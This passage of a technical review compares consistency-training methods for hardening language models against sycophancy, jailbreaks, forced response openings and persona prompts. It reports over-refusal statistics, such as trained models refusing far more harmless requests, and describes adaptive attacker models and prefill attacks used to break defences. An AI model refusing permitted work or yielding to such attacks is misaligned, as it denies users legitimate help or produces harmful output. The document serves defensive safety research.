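Training Gemini 2.5 Flash with both BCT and ACT gave about the same results as BCT alone, even though the methods work differently. With both, 6.6% of attacks succeeded and the model answered 75.7% of harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradient dominated because ACT's weight was so small, and they did not rebalance the two.

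### Reasoning models and adaptive attacks

The jailbreak tests mixed wrappers from training with new ones, but none of the attacks adapted to the trained models. Adversarial logit pairing also looked strong until others attacked it harder. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested both methods on five models that write a chain of thought. They trained each on about 100 jailbreak pairs and 100 ordinary instructions. For the adaptive test, they also trained a separate attacking model against each defended one. The attack success rates and MMLU accuracies were:

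| Model | Fixed attacks, BCT | Fixed attacks, ACT | Adaptive attack, BCT | Adaptive attack, ACT | MMLU: untrained / BCT / ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 4.5% | 1% | 1% | 83.1 / 80.7 / 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.4% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 80.3 / 79.3 / 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0% | 2.4% | 36% | 14% | 60.9 / 58.8 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.3% | 11.2% | 57% | 33% | 69.6 / 69.2 / 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0% | 1.0% | 15.3% | 0% | 75.9 / 73.5 / 70.1 |

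The adaptive attack succeeded at least 88% of the time on every undefended model. ACT defended against it clearly better than BCT on four of the five models, which reverses the earlier ranking. The attack could have been stronger, since it succeeded less often against BCT on Qwen3-1.7B than the fixed attacks did.

One explanation is that BCT's target here included a long chain of thought, so the model may have learned to refuse only after safe reasoning. Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's reasoning with a chain of thought in which the undefended model had decided to comply. ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas BCT models mostly complied. ACT trains the activations just before the reasoning begins, and the decision to refuse may already be present there.

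ACT was more robust than BCT but lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points, a larger drop than BCT's on every model. In both studies, the method that stopped more jailbreaks also had larger side effects, so part of the disagreement may come from how strongly each group trained each method. The jailbreak experiments on reasoning models measured side effects with MMLU, which would not show whether the models refused harmless requests more often.

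### Over-refusal

BCT raised Flash's average refusal rate on harmless requests from about 6% to 24.5%. These requests were chosen to look harmful, so ordinary users would see a much smaller increase. The problem resembles excessive invariance in vision, where a model learns to ignore changes that should alter its answer. A model should not give real instructions for a weapon just because the request has a fictional setting, but that setting may be what makes a request for violent content harmless.

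Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the over-refusal to how they chose runs, which was by the harmonic mean of the share of jailbreaks stopped and the share of harmless requests answered. Some BCT runs refused fewer harmless requests but stopped fewer jailbreaks, and the stricter runs scored higher. On the test averages, BCT had 5.7% attack success and answered 75.5% of harmless requests, for a harmonic mean of about 84%. A run with 12% attack success that answered 80% would score almost the same, so a tiny difference in score can decide between quite different models.

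They also left out examples of helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful, a standard precaution, so that they could compare the methods in isolation. They expect that adding such examples would solve the problem.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, provide evidence on this from a related method. They trained two Llama 3 models on jailbreak prompts, using as targets safe responses that each model had itself given to those prompts. The results for the 8B model were:

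| Training data | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20–22% |
| Jailbreaks only | 2–3% | 74–84% |
| Equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 5–8% | 30–51% |

Mixing in harmless data reversed much of the increase in refusals of harmless prompts, but the refusal rate remained well above its original level and some of the safety gain disappeared. The smaller 3B model still refused 52 to 72% of the harmless prompts after training on the mixture.

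The kind of harmless data also matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless examples built around features of the harmful training prompts that had come to trigger refusals. Over-refusal remained strong with the general instructions, while the smaller set gave a better balance. So the ordinary instructions that Chua and colleagues mixed into BCT would probably not be enough for jailbreak training.

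Shah and colleagues added harmless prompts through the loss itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

The second term applies the same BCT or ACT loss to an ordinary prompt paired with itself, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Adding this term recovered some of the lost capability, especially for BCT.

### Stale training data

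One of two reasons Irpan and colleagues give for training on a model's own fresh responses is specification staleness, which occurs when a dataset reflects outdated guidelines for the model's behaviour. If a company decides that its model should explain its refusals, an old dataset of curt refusals trains the model not to. With consistency training, the developer first uses some other training to change the model's behaviour on clean prompts, then regenerates the targets. This advantage follows from how the method works, and the researchers did not test it experimentally.

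The other reason is capability staleness, where training a newer model on a weaker model's responses makes it less capable. In the sycophancy experiments, the older responses came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on them reduced its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, but Gemma 2 27B did not lose any accuracy.

For jailbreaks, the older responses came from the previous generation of Google's models. The averages over each pair of test sets were:

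| Model | BCT: attack success | BCT: harmless requests answered | Older responses: attack success | Older responses: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.0% | 89.2% | 11.3% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.7% | 91.2% | 11.8% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7% | 75.5% | 12.6% | 85.1% |

Training on older responses beat BCT on two of the three models by the harmonic mean that the study used to choose runs. BCT scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher on MMLU, though its lead on Flash was within the margin of error. BCT's 85.4% on Flash was also about five points below the accuracy that the sycophancy experiments reported for the untrained model, so fresh responses evidently do not prevent all loss of capability.

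Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been outdated enough to do harm. They leave open whether staleness depends on a weaker model's ability or on its different style. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *ThinkSafe* by exchanging safety data between two small reasoning models from different families, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Both models reasoned less accurately with the other's data. Qwen lost 22.6 points, compared with only 0.5 points with its own safety data. Weaker data could explain the loss for Qwen, which was the better reasoner to begin with, but not the loss for DeepSeek.

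Their theory treats this as a question of distance from the original model. Suppose a filter accepts a share $\alpha$ of the model's own responses to a prompt. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over responses and $p^+$ the same distribution restricted to accepted ones. For any other distribution $r$ of accepted responses,

$$\text{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\ln\alpha + \text{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The last term is zero only when $r$ equals $p^+$, so the model's own filtered responses require the smallest change. If the filter accepts 90% of them, the divergence is about 0.11. BCT's targets don't have this guarantee on wrapped prompts because they come from a different prompt. A small divergence doesn't ensure better performance. For example, Qwen3-8B improved at reasoning when it trained on safety data from much larger models.

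### Consistently unsafe models

BCT and ACT rely on the model already behaving well on clean prompts, and where it doesn't, they can make it consistently unsafe. Irpan and colleagues filter out harmful requests that the model answers when asked directly, but this doesn't teach the model to refuse them. People still have to supply the clean prompts and the wrappers.

The sycophancy data had no such filter, and there is evidence of the risk. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* reports that consistency training generally amplified sycophancy in models deliberately trained to misbehave.

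## Whether invariance to one kind of prompt carries over to others

BCT and ACT train a model to ignore particular additions to a prompt, but a deployed model will also receive additions it wasn't trained on. Chua and colleagues had already found that training on one biasing cue helps with some other cues but barely affects the rest. In June 2026, Gautam, Shah and colleagues tested transfer between much less similar failures and added two training methods that match other parts of the network.

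### Two more internal targets

Each layer of a language model has two main parts, attention and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. Each of its several heads gives every token a set of weights, adding up to 1, over that token and the ones before it. The MLP then processes each token separately. ACT, the method from Irpan and colleagues, matches the residual stream, to which both parts add their outputs, while the new methods use values computed inside the two parts.

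For a wrapped prompt $p_w$ and its clean version $p_c$, let $m_{t,l}(p)$ be the list of values inside the MLP for token $t$ at layer $l$. MLP consistency training lowers

$$\ell_{\text{MLP}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[1-\cos\big(m_{t,l}(p_w),\,m_{t,l}(p_c)\big)\Big]$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their magnitudes. Training changes only the attention weights, so it can lower this loss only by changing what attention passes to the frozen MLPs.

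Attention consistency training compares the attention weights $a_{t,l,h}(p)$ of each head $h$:

$$\ell_{\text{Att}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l,h}\Big[\text{JSD}\big(a_{t,l,h}(p_w),\,a_{t,l,h}(p_c)\big)\Big]$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are from their average $M$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

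Suppose an attention head puts all its weight on the question when the prompt is clean, but 0.6 on the question and 0.4 on the user's remark when the prompt is wrapped with one. The average of the two distributions is (0.8, 0.2), and their Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is about 0.16. The KL divergence from the wrapped distribution to the clean one would be infinite, because the clean one gives the remark no weight. The JSD never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

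The choice of distance made a large difference for the MLP method. On Gemma 3 4B, cosine distance reduced the biased reasoning rate by 87% and squared distance by 69%. Rescaling the lists to unit length before taking the squared distance reduced it by only 33%. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to discarding information about magnitude, but that can't be the reason, because cosine distance discards the same information. For lists of unit length, the squared distance is exactly $2(1-\cos)$, so the two losses differ only by a constant factor. The poor result more likely comes from the scale of the loss or another training detail.

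### Six failures and four methods

Besides sycophancy and jailbreaks, the study covers four failures:

- A prompt contains biographical facts about some person, and the model starts to answer as that person.
- Someone else writes the first words of the model's response, and the model continues from them into a harmful answer.
- A user rejects the model's answers many times in a row, and the model begins to write text that resembles distress.
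- A model misbehaves when it sees a prompt from its own training. This is a side effect of inoculation prompting, in which developers fine-tune on harmful data together with a system prompt that describes the bad behaviour. The behaviour becomes tied to that prompt, and comes back when the prompt does.

Lower numbers are better throughout the table:

| Failure and measure | Untrained | BCT | ACT | Attention | MLP |
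|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion: biased reasoning rate, relative to untrained | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Jailbreaks: attack success on ClearHarm | 35% | 36% | not tested | 27% | 37% |
| Personas: harmful personas adopted | 93% | 0% | 39% | 49% | 0% |
| Forced openings: added harmful compliance | 36% | 0% | 80% | 36% | damaged the model |
| Repeated rejection: distress score, 0 to 10 | 4.50 | 0.54 | 5.31 | 6.11 | 5.87 |
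| Training-time prompt: misaligned responses | 29–40% | near 0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The first two rows are averages over five models. The persona results come from Gemma 2 27B, the next two rows from Gemma 3 27B, and the last row from three Llama and Qwen models.

BCT worked on all four added failures, while the activation methods were far better against wrong suggestions. Neither BCT nor the activation methods did much against jailbreaks. Matching attention helped on average, but it raised attack success from 6% to 27% on a Qwen model that already refused almost all jailbreak attempts. BCT's failure against jailbreaks is surprising because Irpan and colleagues had used it to reduce attack success on Gemma 3 27B to about 15%. For that model, Gautam and colleagues had only 164 requests left after filtering and trained a small LoRA module, so their training may have been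 too limited.

Training with BCT on facts about a single dictator stopped the model from adopting any of 44 personas. Training on facts about Gandhi worked just as well, so the model had evidently learned to keep its own identity whatever the biography. It also stopped adopting all 20 harmless personas, so it hardly distinguished them from harmful ones. Gautam and colleagues nevertheless credit BCT with preserving that distinction, because the model's answers still scored well on alignment in both cases. The MLP method did worse, lowering the alignment score under harmless personas from 90 to 60. The training questions included the four test questions, so the experiment shows transfer to new personas but not to new questions.

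For the training-time prompt, BCT needed only about 200 responses that the model had written without that prompt. It also worked on most paraphrases and indirect versions of the prompt. A control that trained on 200 ordinary instructions closed only part of the gap. Because the wrapper here is an instruction from the developer, a model that learns to ignore it may start to ignore legitimate system prompts too. BCT had already made GPT-3.5 worse at following instructions that look like mistakes.

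### Why matching the prompt cannot repair the response

A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a response can't change the activations of its prompt. With a forced opening, the clean and wrapped versions have the same prompt, so their activations match at every prompt token before training starts. The ACT, attention and MLP losses are therefore already zero, even though the model may be about to write something harmful.

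BCT avoids this problem because it trains the response itself. Gautam and colleagues modified it for forced openings, training the model's next-word predictions throughout the opening to move closer to its prediction at the start of a normal response. They also added a small amount of ordinary training on refusals. After this training, forced openings did not increase compliance on 50 test prompts for either of two models. However, they did not test training on the refusals alone, so it is unclear how much of this came from consistency.

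ACT training changed the models, which it should not have done if the activation methods had no training signal at all. It more than doubled Gemma's compliance with forced openings and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy from 59.4% to 50.6%.

Distress poses a similar problem for activation matching. The question comes before the rejections, so its activations are the same with or without them. To get a usable signal, the researchers extended the matching to the model's latest response and the rejection that followed, but these tokens have no proper counterpart in the clean prompt, which contains only the question. The loss fell during training, but the model's behaviour did not improve. BCT instead used 1,868 pairs, each matching a rejection-filled conversation with a calm response that the model had usually written when given only the question.

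Distress got worse on the judged scores but not on every measure. In one version of the test, the model could end the conversation with a shutdown command. On puzzles, the untrained model used the command in 47% of conversations, compared with 36 to 43% after activation training and 0% after BCT.

A user's wrong suggestion is different because it can come before the question and change the activations there, and activation methods can correct that change. Gautam and colleagues recommend activation methods for this kind of wrapper and BCT for faults that develop over the response. Their advice fits their results on forced openings and distress well. It fits their persona results less well, since BCT worked best there even though the facts can come before the question.

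### Transfer between failures

To test transfer, the researchers took three successful runs on Gemma 3 27B and tested each on four failures:

| Training | Sycophancy, relative to untrained | Attack success, ClearHarm | Distress score | Added compliance, forced openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, MLP method | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, BCT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
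| Distress, BCT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Gautam and colleagues explain the pattern by what a model must learn to correct each failure. A model facing a wrong suggestion or a jailbreak has to resist misleading context, so training on one should help with the other. A model facing repeated rejection has to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. On this account, distress training raised attack success from 0.49 to 0.87 because it taught the model to keep cooperating.

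That figure is probably a labelling error. In the detailed results for the same experiment, 0.49 and 0.87 are the shares of harmful requests that the model *refused* before and after distress training. Shah's earlier report in *Gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion* also gives a rise in refusals from 49% to 87%, and treats it as an improvement. If these are right, attack success fell to about 13%, and the main example of harmful transfer is an example of helpful transfer. Shah accordingly gave the opposite explanation, that many failures share a cause. Context pulls the model away from its usual behaviour, so training it to hold steady against one kind of pressure helps against others.

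Other entries are also hard to reconcile with the idea of matching corrections. Jailbreak training cut the distress score by 82%, though the two failures supposedly need opposite corrections. It did not reduce jailbreaks, since the difference between 0.51 and 0.49 on about 100 prompts is noise. The drop in sycophancy to 0.42 therefore did not come from a successful habit of refusing. BCT trained directly on sycophancy reduced it less in the same model, leaving 66% of the original bias on one test and 92% on another.

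The MLP method raised distress after training on sycophancy, but it did so by almost the same amount after training on distress, so the method itself is a likelier cause than a conflict between two corrections. The gains on forced openings are also doubtful. The table uses a starting value of 0.52, but the detailed results give 0.36 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B. If 0.36 is the correct starting value, no row shows a clear improvement.

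Some apparent transfer comes from fine-tuning in general. After training on ordinary instructions, with no consistency objective, Gemma refused 65% of the ClearHarm requests. On multiple-choice questions with a wrong suggestion, it avoided sycophancy 74% of the time, up from 65% before training. Distress training with BCT raised that rate only to 71%, which Shah had counted as a benefit of consistency training. On a different test, in which users describe themselves and their opinions, every version trained on distress data became slightly more sycophantic.

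Transfer also depended on prompt layout. When facts about five notorious people came before the question, distress training with BCT raised Gemma's average alignment score from 52.6 to 62.5, but when the same facts came after the question, the score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. The failure and the desired correction are the same in both cases, so a theory based only on corrections would not predict the difference. Gautam and colleagues suggest that facts after the question look like a request for role-play, and that the model had learned to cooperate with requests. Shah reported no significant change for that layout, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

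The results, all from one model, show that consistency training on one failure can affect others, sometimes strongly. They do not yet give a reliable way to predict which ones.

### A shared pathway for activation methods

The researchers also asked whether the methods change a network in the same way. For each one, they ran Gemma 3 4B on 300 questions with a wrong suggestion and averaged the change in its activations:

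$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{trained}}(x) - h_{\text{untrained}}(x)\big]$$

At a middle layer, ACT, attention matching and MLP matching produced changes in similar directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79. BCT's change was nearly unrelated to theirs at that layer and pointed partly the opposite way at a deeper layer, with cosine similarities from −0.22 to −0.45.

Two interventions tested whether these directions affect the answer. Adding a method's direction to the untrained model shifted its answers, and cancelling the resulting change in the residual stream at a later layer removed nearly all of the effect. This was also true of BCT, so all four methods act through the residual stream. The researchers also selected questions that the untrained model got wrong and an activation-trained model got right. Copying one layer's activations from the ACT model into the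 untrained model corrected its answers to 78% of them.

The evidence that the activation methods share a pathway is therefore quite good, but the evidence that BCT finds a different solution is weaker. In the main experiments, BCT left Gemma 3 4B's biased reasoning rate on this kind of question unchanged at 52%, while the other methods brought it below 4%. If the comparison used similar runs, BCT's direction may differ because BCT had not reduced the bias. A fairer test would compare methods that had reduced sycophancy equally.

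### Equal treatment instead of identical answers

In all of these experiments, the model should respond the same way to both versions of a prompt, but political questions often need comparable responses instead. A request to criticise Christianity and one to criticise Islam should get different text, but the model should not give a detailed critique of one religion and refuse to criticise the other. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat such uneven responses as a consistency problem in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Their test asks for arguments for and against each subject in 50 pairs from opposite sides of politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights.

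For sentiment consistency, a judge model reads both responses together and uses a list of 38 techniques to look for uneven rhetoric, such as caveats on only one side. For helpfulness consistency, the judge rates each response separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the score is the average. Despite its name, this score does not compare the two sides, so a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets 50%, the same as a model that partially helps both.

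A model that hedges on everything is even-handed but useless, much like a model that satisfies a consistency loss by giving constant answers. A model that enthusiastically argues whatever the prompt asks is helpful but may use slanted rhetoric. The training therefore rewards both even-handedness and helpfulness, using reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B with 500 prompts for each.

On the sentiment prompts, another model first writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning response to an open question about a topic. The judge then places the trained model's response on a scale between them and rates how helpful it is. The reward is the product of two scores:

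| Response | Balance score | Helpfulness score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Because the parts of the reward are multiplied, the model can't earn a high reward through balance alone. The training scores each response against an outside standard and never compares the responses to two paired prompts. It therefore resembles supervised training more than BCT does, and the test measures evenness across pairs afterwards. The outside standard can also be biased. When Phan and colleagues checked four models as possible writers of the slanted examples, GPT-5.5 produced pairs distinct enough to use only 45% of the time.

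Training raised sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models tested scored 47.4% and 87.6%. Prompting was less effective. Adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its sentiment score by 11.5 points and lowered its helpfulness score by 11.9.

The effects carried over to three held-out tests. The score rose from 82% to 98% on a public benchmark that measures whether a model helps or declines equally on opposing political requests. This test resembles the training task, so the other two are stronger evidence of transfer. In one of them, the model repeatedly chooses between outcomes for different groups of people, and researchers use these choices to estimate how many lives in one group it treats as equal to one life in another. The average distance from equal valuation, on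 a base-10 logarithmic scale, fell from 1.58 to 0.52 for race and from 1.45 to 0.68 for political orientation. For race, a typical gap therefore shrank from a factor of about 38 to about 3.3. For public figures, it shrank much less, from a factor of about 35 to 15.

In the third test, the model chooses between policy proposals, and its choices place it on an axis where leading Democrats are around −10 and leading Republicans around +10. Training moved the model from −8.1 to −5.0. The training rewarded balanced writing and did not involve policy choices, so this shift is a side effect, which a developer may or may not want. Phan and colleagues point out that the midpoint between two parties is not necessarily the consensus view.

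Like augmentation, equal treatment rests on an assumption about validity, in this case that the two subjects deserve similar treatment. One pair in the test is veganism and the carnivore diet, and a model that described the evidence for both as equally strong might be misrepresenting the research. The list of manipulation techniques includes false balance, which means giving unequal arguments equal weight. A judge can penalise this only if it can tell which arguments are stronger, and it can't determine that just by comparing two responses.

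## Training on the model's own current responses

BCT trains a model on responses it wrote to clean prompts before training began, so all of them start well. The model may start badly on a wrapped prompt, and BCT gives it no practice in recovering. On-policy consistency training (OPCT), a method from May 2026, instead trains the model on its current responses to wrapped prompts.

OPCT adapts on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and a teacher model grades every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from a company that offers model training, gives two reasons for this method. A student that learns only from its teacher's text never trains on the situations its own mistakes create, so one early mistake can lead to many more. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, but it usually gives a whole response a single score, which doesn't show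 where the mistake was.

### Scoring each token

In OPCT the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, and its only advantage is a better prompt. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student writes a response to the wrapped prompt.
2. The teacher receives the clean prompt and the student's response, and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

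For a clean prompt $x$ and a wrapped prompt $\tilde x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x)}\sum_t\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before $y_t$. Averaged over the tokens that the student might write next, the bracket is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. Researchers call this direction the reverse KL.

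Suppose a user asks for 5 + 7 and adds that they think it is 13. The student writes two tokens, "Answer:" and "13":

| Token | Student's probability, wrapped prompt | Teacher's probability, clean prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | 0.90 | 0.90 | $\ln(0.90/0.90) = 0$ |
| "13" | 0.60 | 0.02 | $\ln(0.02/0.60) \approx -3.40$ |

Training makes "13" less likely and leaves "Answer:" unchanged. The probability of "12" is 0.40 under the student and 0.98 under the teacher, so if the student had written "12", the score would have been about +0.90. The reverse KL at this position is $0.6\times3.40-0.4\times0.90$, or about 1.68.

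BCT's cross-entropy loss corresponds to the forward KL, which takes the teacher's distribution as its first argument. The forward KL penalises a student for giving low probability to responses the teacher often writes, while the reverse KL penalises it for writing responses the teacher rarely would. If the teacher uses three refusals equally often and the student always uses one of them, the reverse KL is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, but the forward KL is infinite. A student trained with the reverse KL can therefore settle on a few safe phrasings. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that training with the reverse KL makes responses less varied and gives an unstable training signal where the teacher is uncertain.

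OPCT differs from both BCT and FixMatch in what stays fixed during training:

| | BCT | FixMatch | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the student trains on | A stored response | A newly distorted image | Its own new response |
| Source of the target | The original model, once | The model in training, at every step | The original model, at every step |

OPCT keeps the teacher fixed while the model's responses change during training, so it avoids the self-reinforced errors of FixMatch. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that a fixed teacher also worked better than one updated during training in a related method for mathematics.

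### Sycophancy

The researchers who developed OPCT tested it against sycophancy on Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b. The training set had about 5,000 multiple-choice questions and 14,222 wrapped versions in which a user favours a wrong answer. BCT used one stored response per question, while OPCT sampled four new responses to each wrapped prompt. The table shows how often each model chose the suggested answer on 2,000 new questions, with the biased reasoning rate in brackets:

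| Model | Untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% (10.3) | 12.9% (6.6) | 8.6% (2.5) |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% (13.3) | 12.0% (6.6) | 8.9% (3.5) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% (5.6) | 8.7% (3.3) | 6.7% (1.2) |
| Average | 15.4% (9.7) | 11.2% (5.5) | 8.1% (2.4) |

The two figures in each cell differ by 5 to 6 points, about how often the models pick that wrong answer without any suggestion. So only about 2.4 points of OPCT's 8.1% come from the user's influence, and its lead over BCT is larger than it appears from the headline rates. Accuracy on clean prompts barely changed.

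As in the original BCT tests, every suggestion was wrong, so the results don't show whether the models also learned to ignore good advice. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this for BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching on two small models in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. On questions that a model got wrong by itself, they suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Training reduced the effect of both kinds of suggestion about equally. They did not test OPCT, but its loss is also lowest when a suggestion has no effect.

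OPCT may also discourage a model from mentioning the suggestion, as BCT does, because the teacher's prompt doesn't contain it. If the student starts to write "You suggested" and gives "You" a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives it 0.001, the score is about −5.7, a heavier penalty than the wrong answer received in the example above. The OPCT experiments did not measure how often models mentioned the cue. In one published example, gpt-oss-20b still pointed out after OPCT that the user wanted an argument for a wrong answer.

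### Jailbreaks and adaptive attacks

For jailbreaks, the researchers replaced Nemotron-30B with Qwen3-4B. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, each with one role-play or scenario wrapper, and kept 100 for testing. On the fixed test set, attacks succeeded 32 to 38% of the time before training. BCT and OPCT lowered this rate about equally. After BCT, it was 0% for Qwen3-4B, 4% for Qwen3-8B and 0% for gpt-oss-20b. After OPCT, it was 0%, 0% and 1%, respectively.

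The adaptive test was harder. The researchers trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, then ran it on 83 requests that it had not practised on. A request counted as broken if any of 40 attempts succeeded:

| Model | Untrained | BCT, main text | BCT, appendix | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | about 12% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | about 4% | 12.0% | 1% |
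| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | about equal to OPCT | 0% | 0% |

The paper gives two different averages for BCT's loss, 13% in the abstract and 5% in the results, so the figures for each model are a better guide. These also come in two versions, and the difference matters on Qwen3-8B. BCT's rate there is either 4%, which is three broken requests to OPCT's one and could be chance, or 12%, which is ten. OPCT's advantage on Qwen3-4B is clear in both versions.

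Published defences often fail against stronger attacks designed to break them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found this for jailbreak defences, and the same had already happened to adversarial logit pairing. OPCT's near-perfect results come from tests against one type of attacker with a limited number of attempts.

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a method closely related to OPCT against a wider range of attacks. It also uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher, but the teacher receives the user's request with an added safety instruction. They compared this method with ThinkSafe, which trains on a stored set of the model's own safe responses. On-policy training gave better protection against forced openings on all five models, and on two of them no forced opening succeeded. But it did worse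 than ThinkSafe on three of the five against an attacker that keeps revising its prompt. On Qwen3-8B, this attack succeeded 12.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for ThinkSafe.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the results on forced openings are good because the on-policy loss is largest over the first ten tokens of a response. The teacher and the untrained student disagree most over these tokens, where the model usually commits to refusing or complying. Ordinary fine-tuning instead gives every token of a stored response the same weight.

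### Safety facts in the teacher's prompt

In the third test, the teacher receives the extra text. Its system prompt states a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes. The student receives only the user's question, such as a request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. Training pushes the student to respond as it would if it had been given the safety fact. The model thus learns to use knowledge it already has, whereas a model trained to ignore a user's guess learns to disregard something.

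The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b on 54 facts about medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, and tested them on 50 facts about animals, children and the outdoors. To reward reliability, they measured the share of prompts for each fact that got an adequate response and checked it against nine thresholds between 0 and 100%, most of them high. A fact with a 90% pass rate meets only four of the nine thresholds, so it contributes 0.44 to the average.

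On two models, OPCT scored higher than supervised training on stored teacher responses, and on the third it scored about the same. But on Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, OPCT made about 700 updates, while supervised training made about 260 at a tenth of the learning rate. Supervised training may therefore have taught these models less.

A refusal also counted as an adequate response, so a model could raise its score by refusing more. To check for this, the researchers asked the models harmless questions on similar subjects. Only Llama's score fell noticeably, from 0.89 to 0.81. This check counts only one-sentence refusals as failures, so it would miss longer ones.

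### Loss of capability

The researchers also tested the jailbreak-trained models on difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond), mathematics problems (MATH-500) and precise instructions (IFEval):

| Model | Training | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | OPCT | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
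| | BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | OPCT | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | OPCT | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

BCT caused gpt-oss-20b to collapse, in the sense of losing capability, even though every target was a response from the original model. The paper's text describes its accuracy as single-digit on all three benchmarks, although the detailed result for IFEval is 10.2%. The model scored 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so it mostly failed to give a usable answer. It also refused many more harmless requests than the OPCT version. Its perfect defence against the adaptive attacker is therefore worth very little.

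OPCT lowered benchmark scores less than BCT did, but Qwen3-8B still lost 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and 22 on MATH-500, where its loss with BCT was only slightly larger. The gap was wider in the sycophancy experiments, where BCT lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on the three benchmarks by 15 to 35 points and OPCT lowered them by no more than about 7.

OPCT's use of the model's current responses may reduce forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models forget more the further they move from the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task, and that on-policy methods reach the same performance while moving less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with on-policy data, though the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52.

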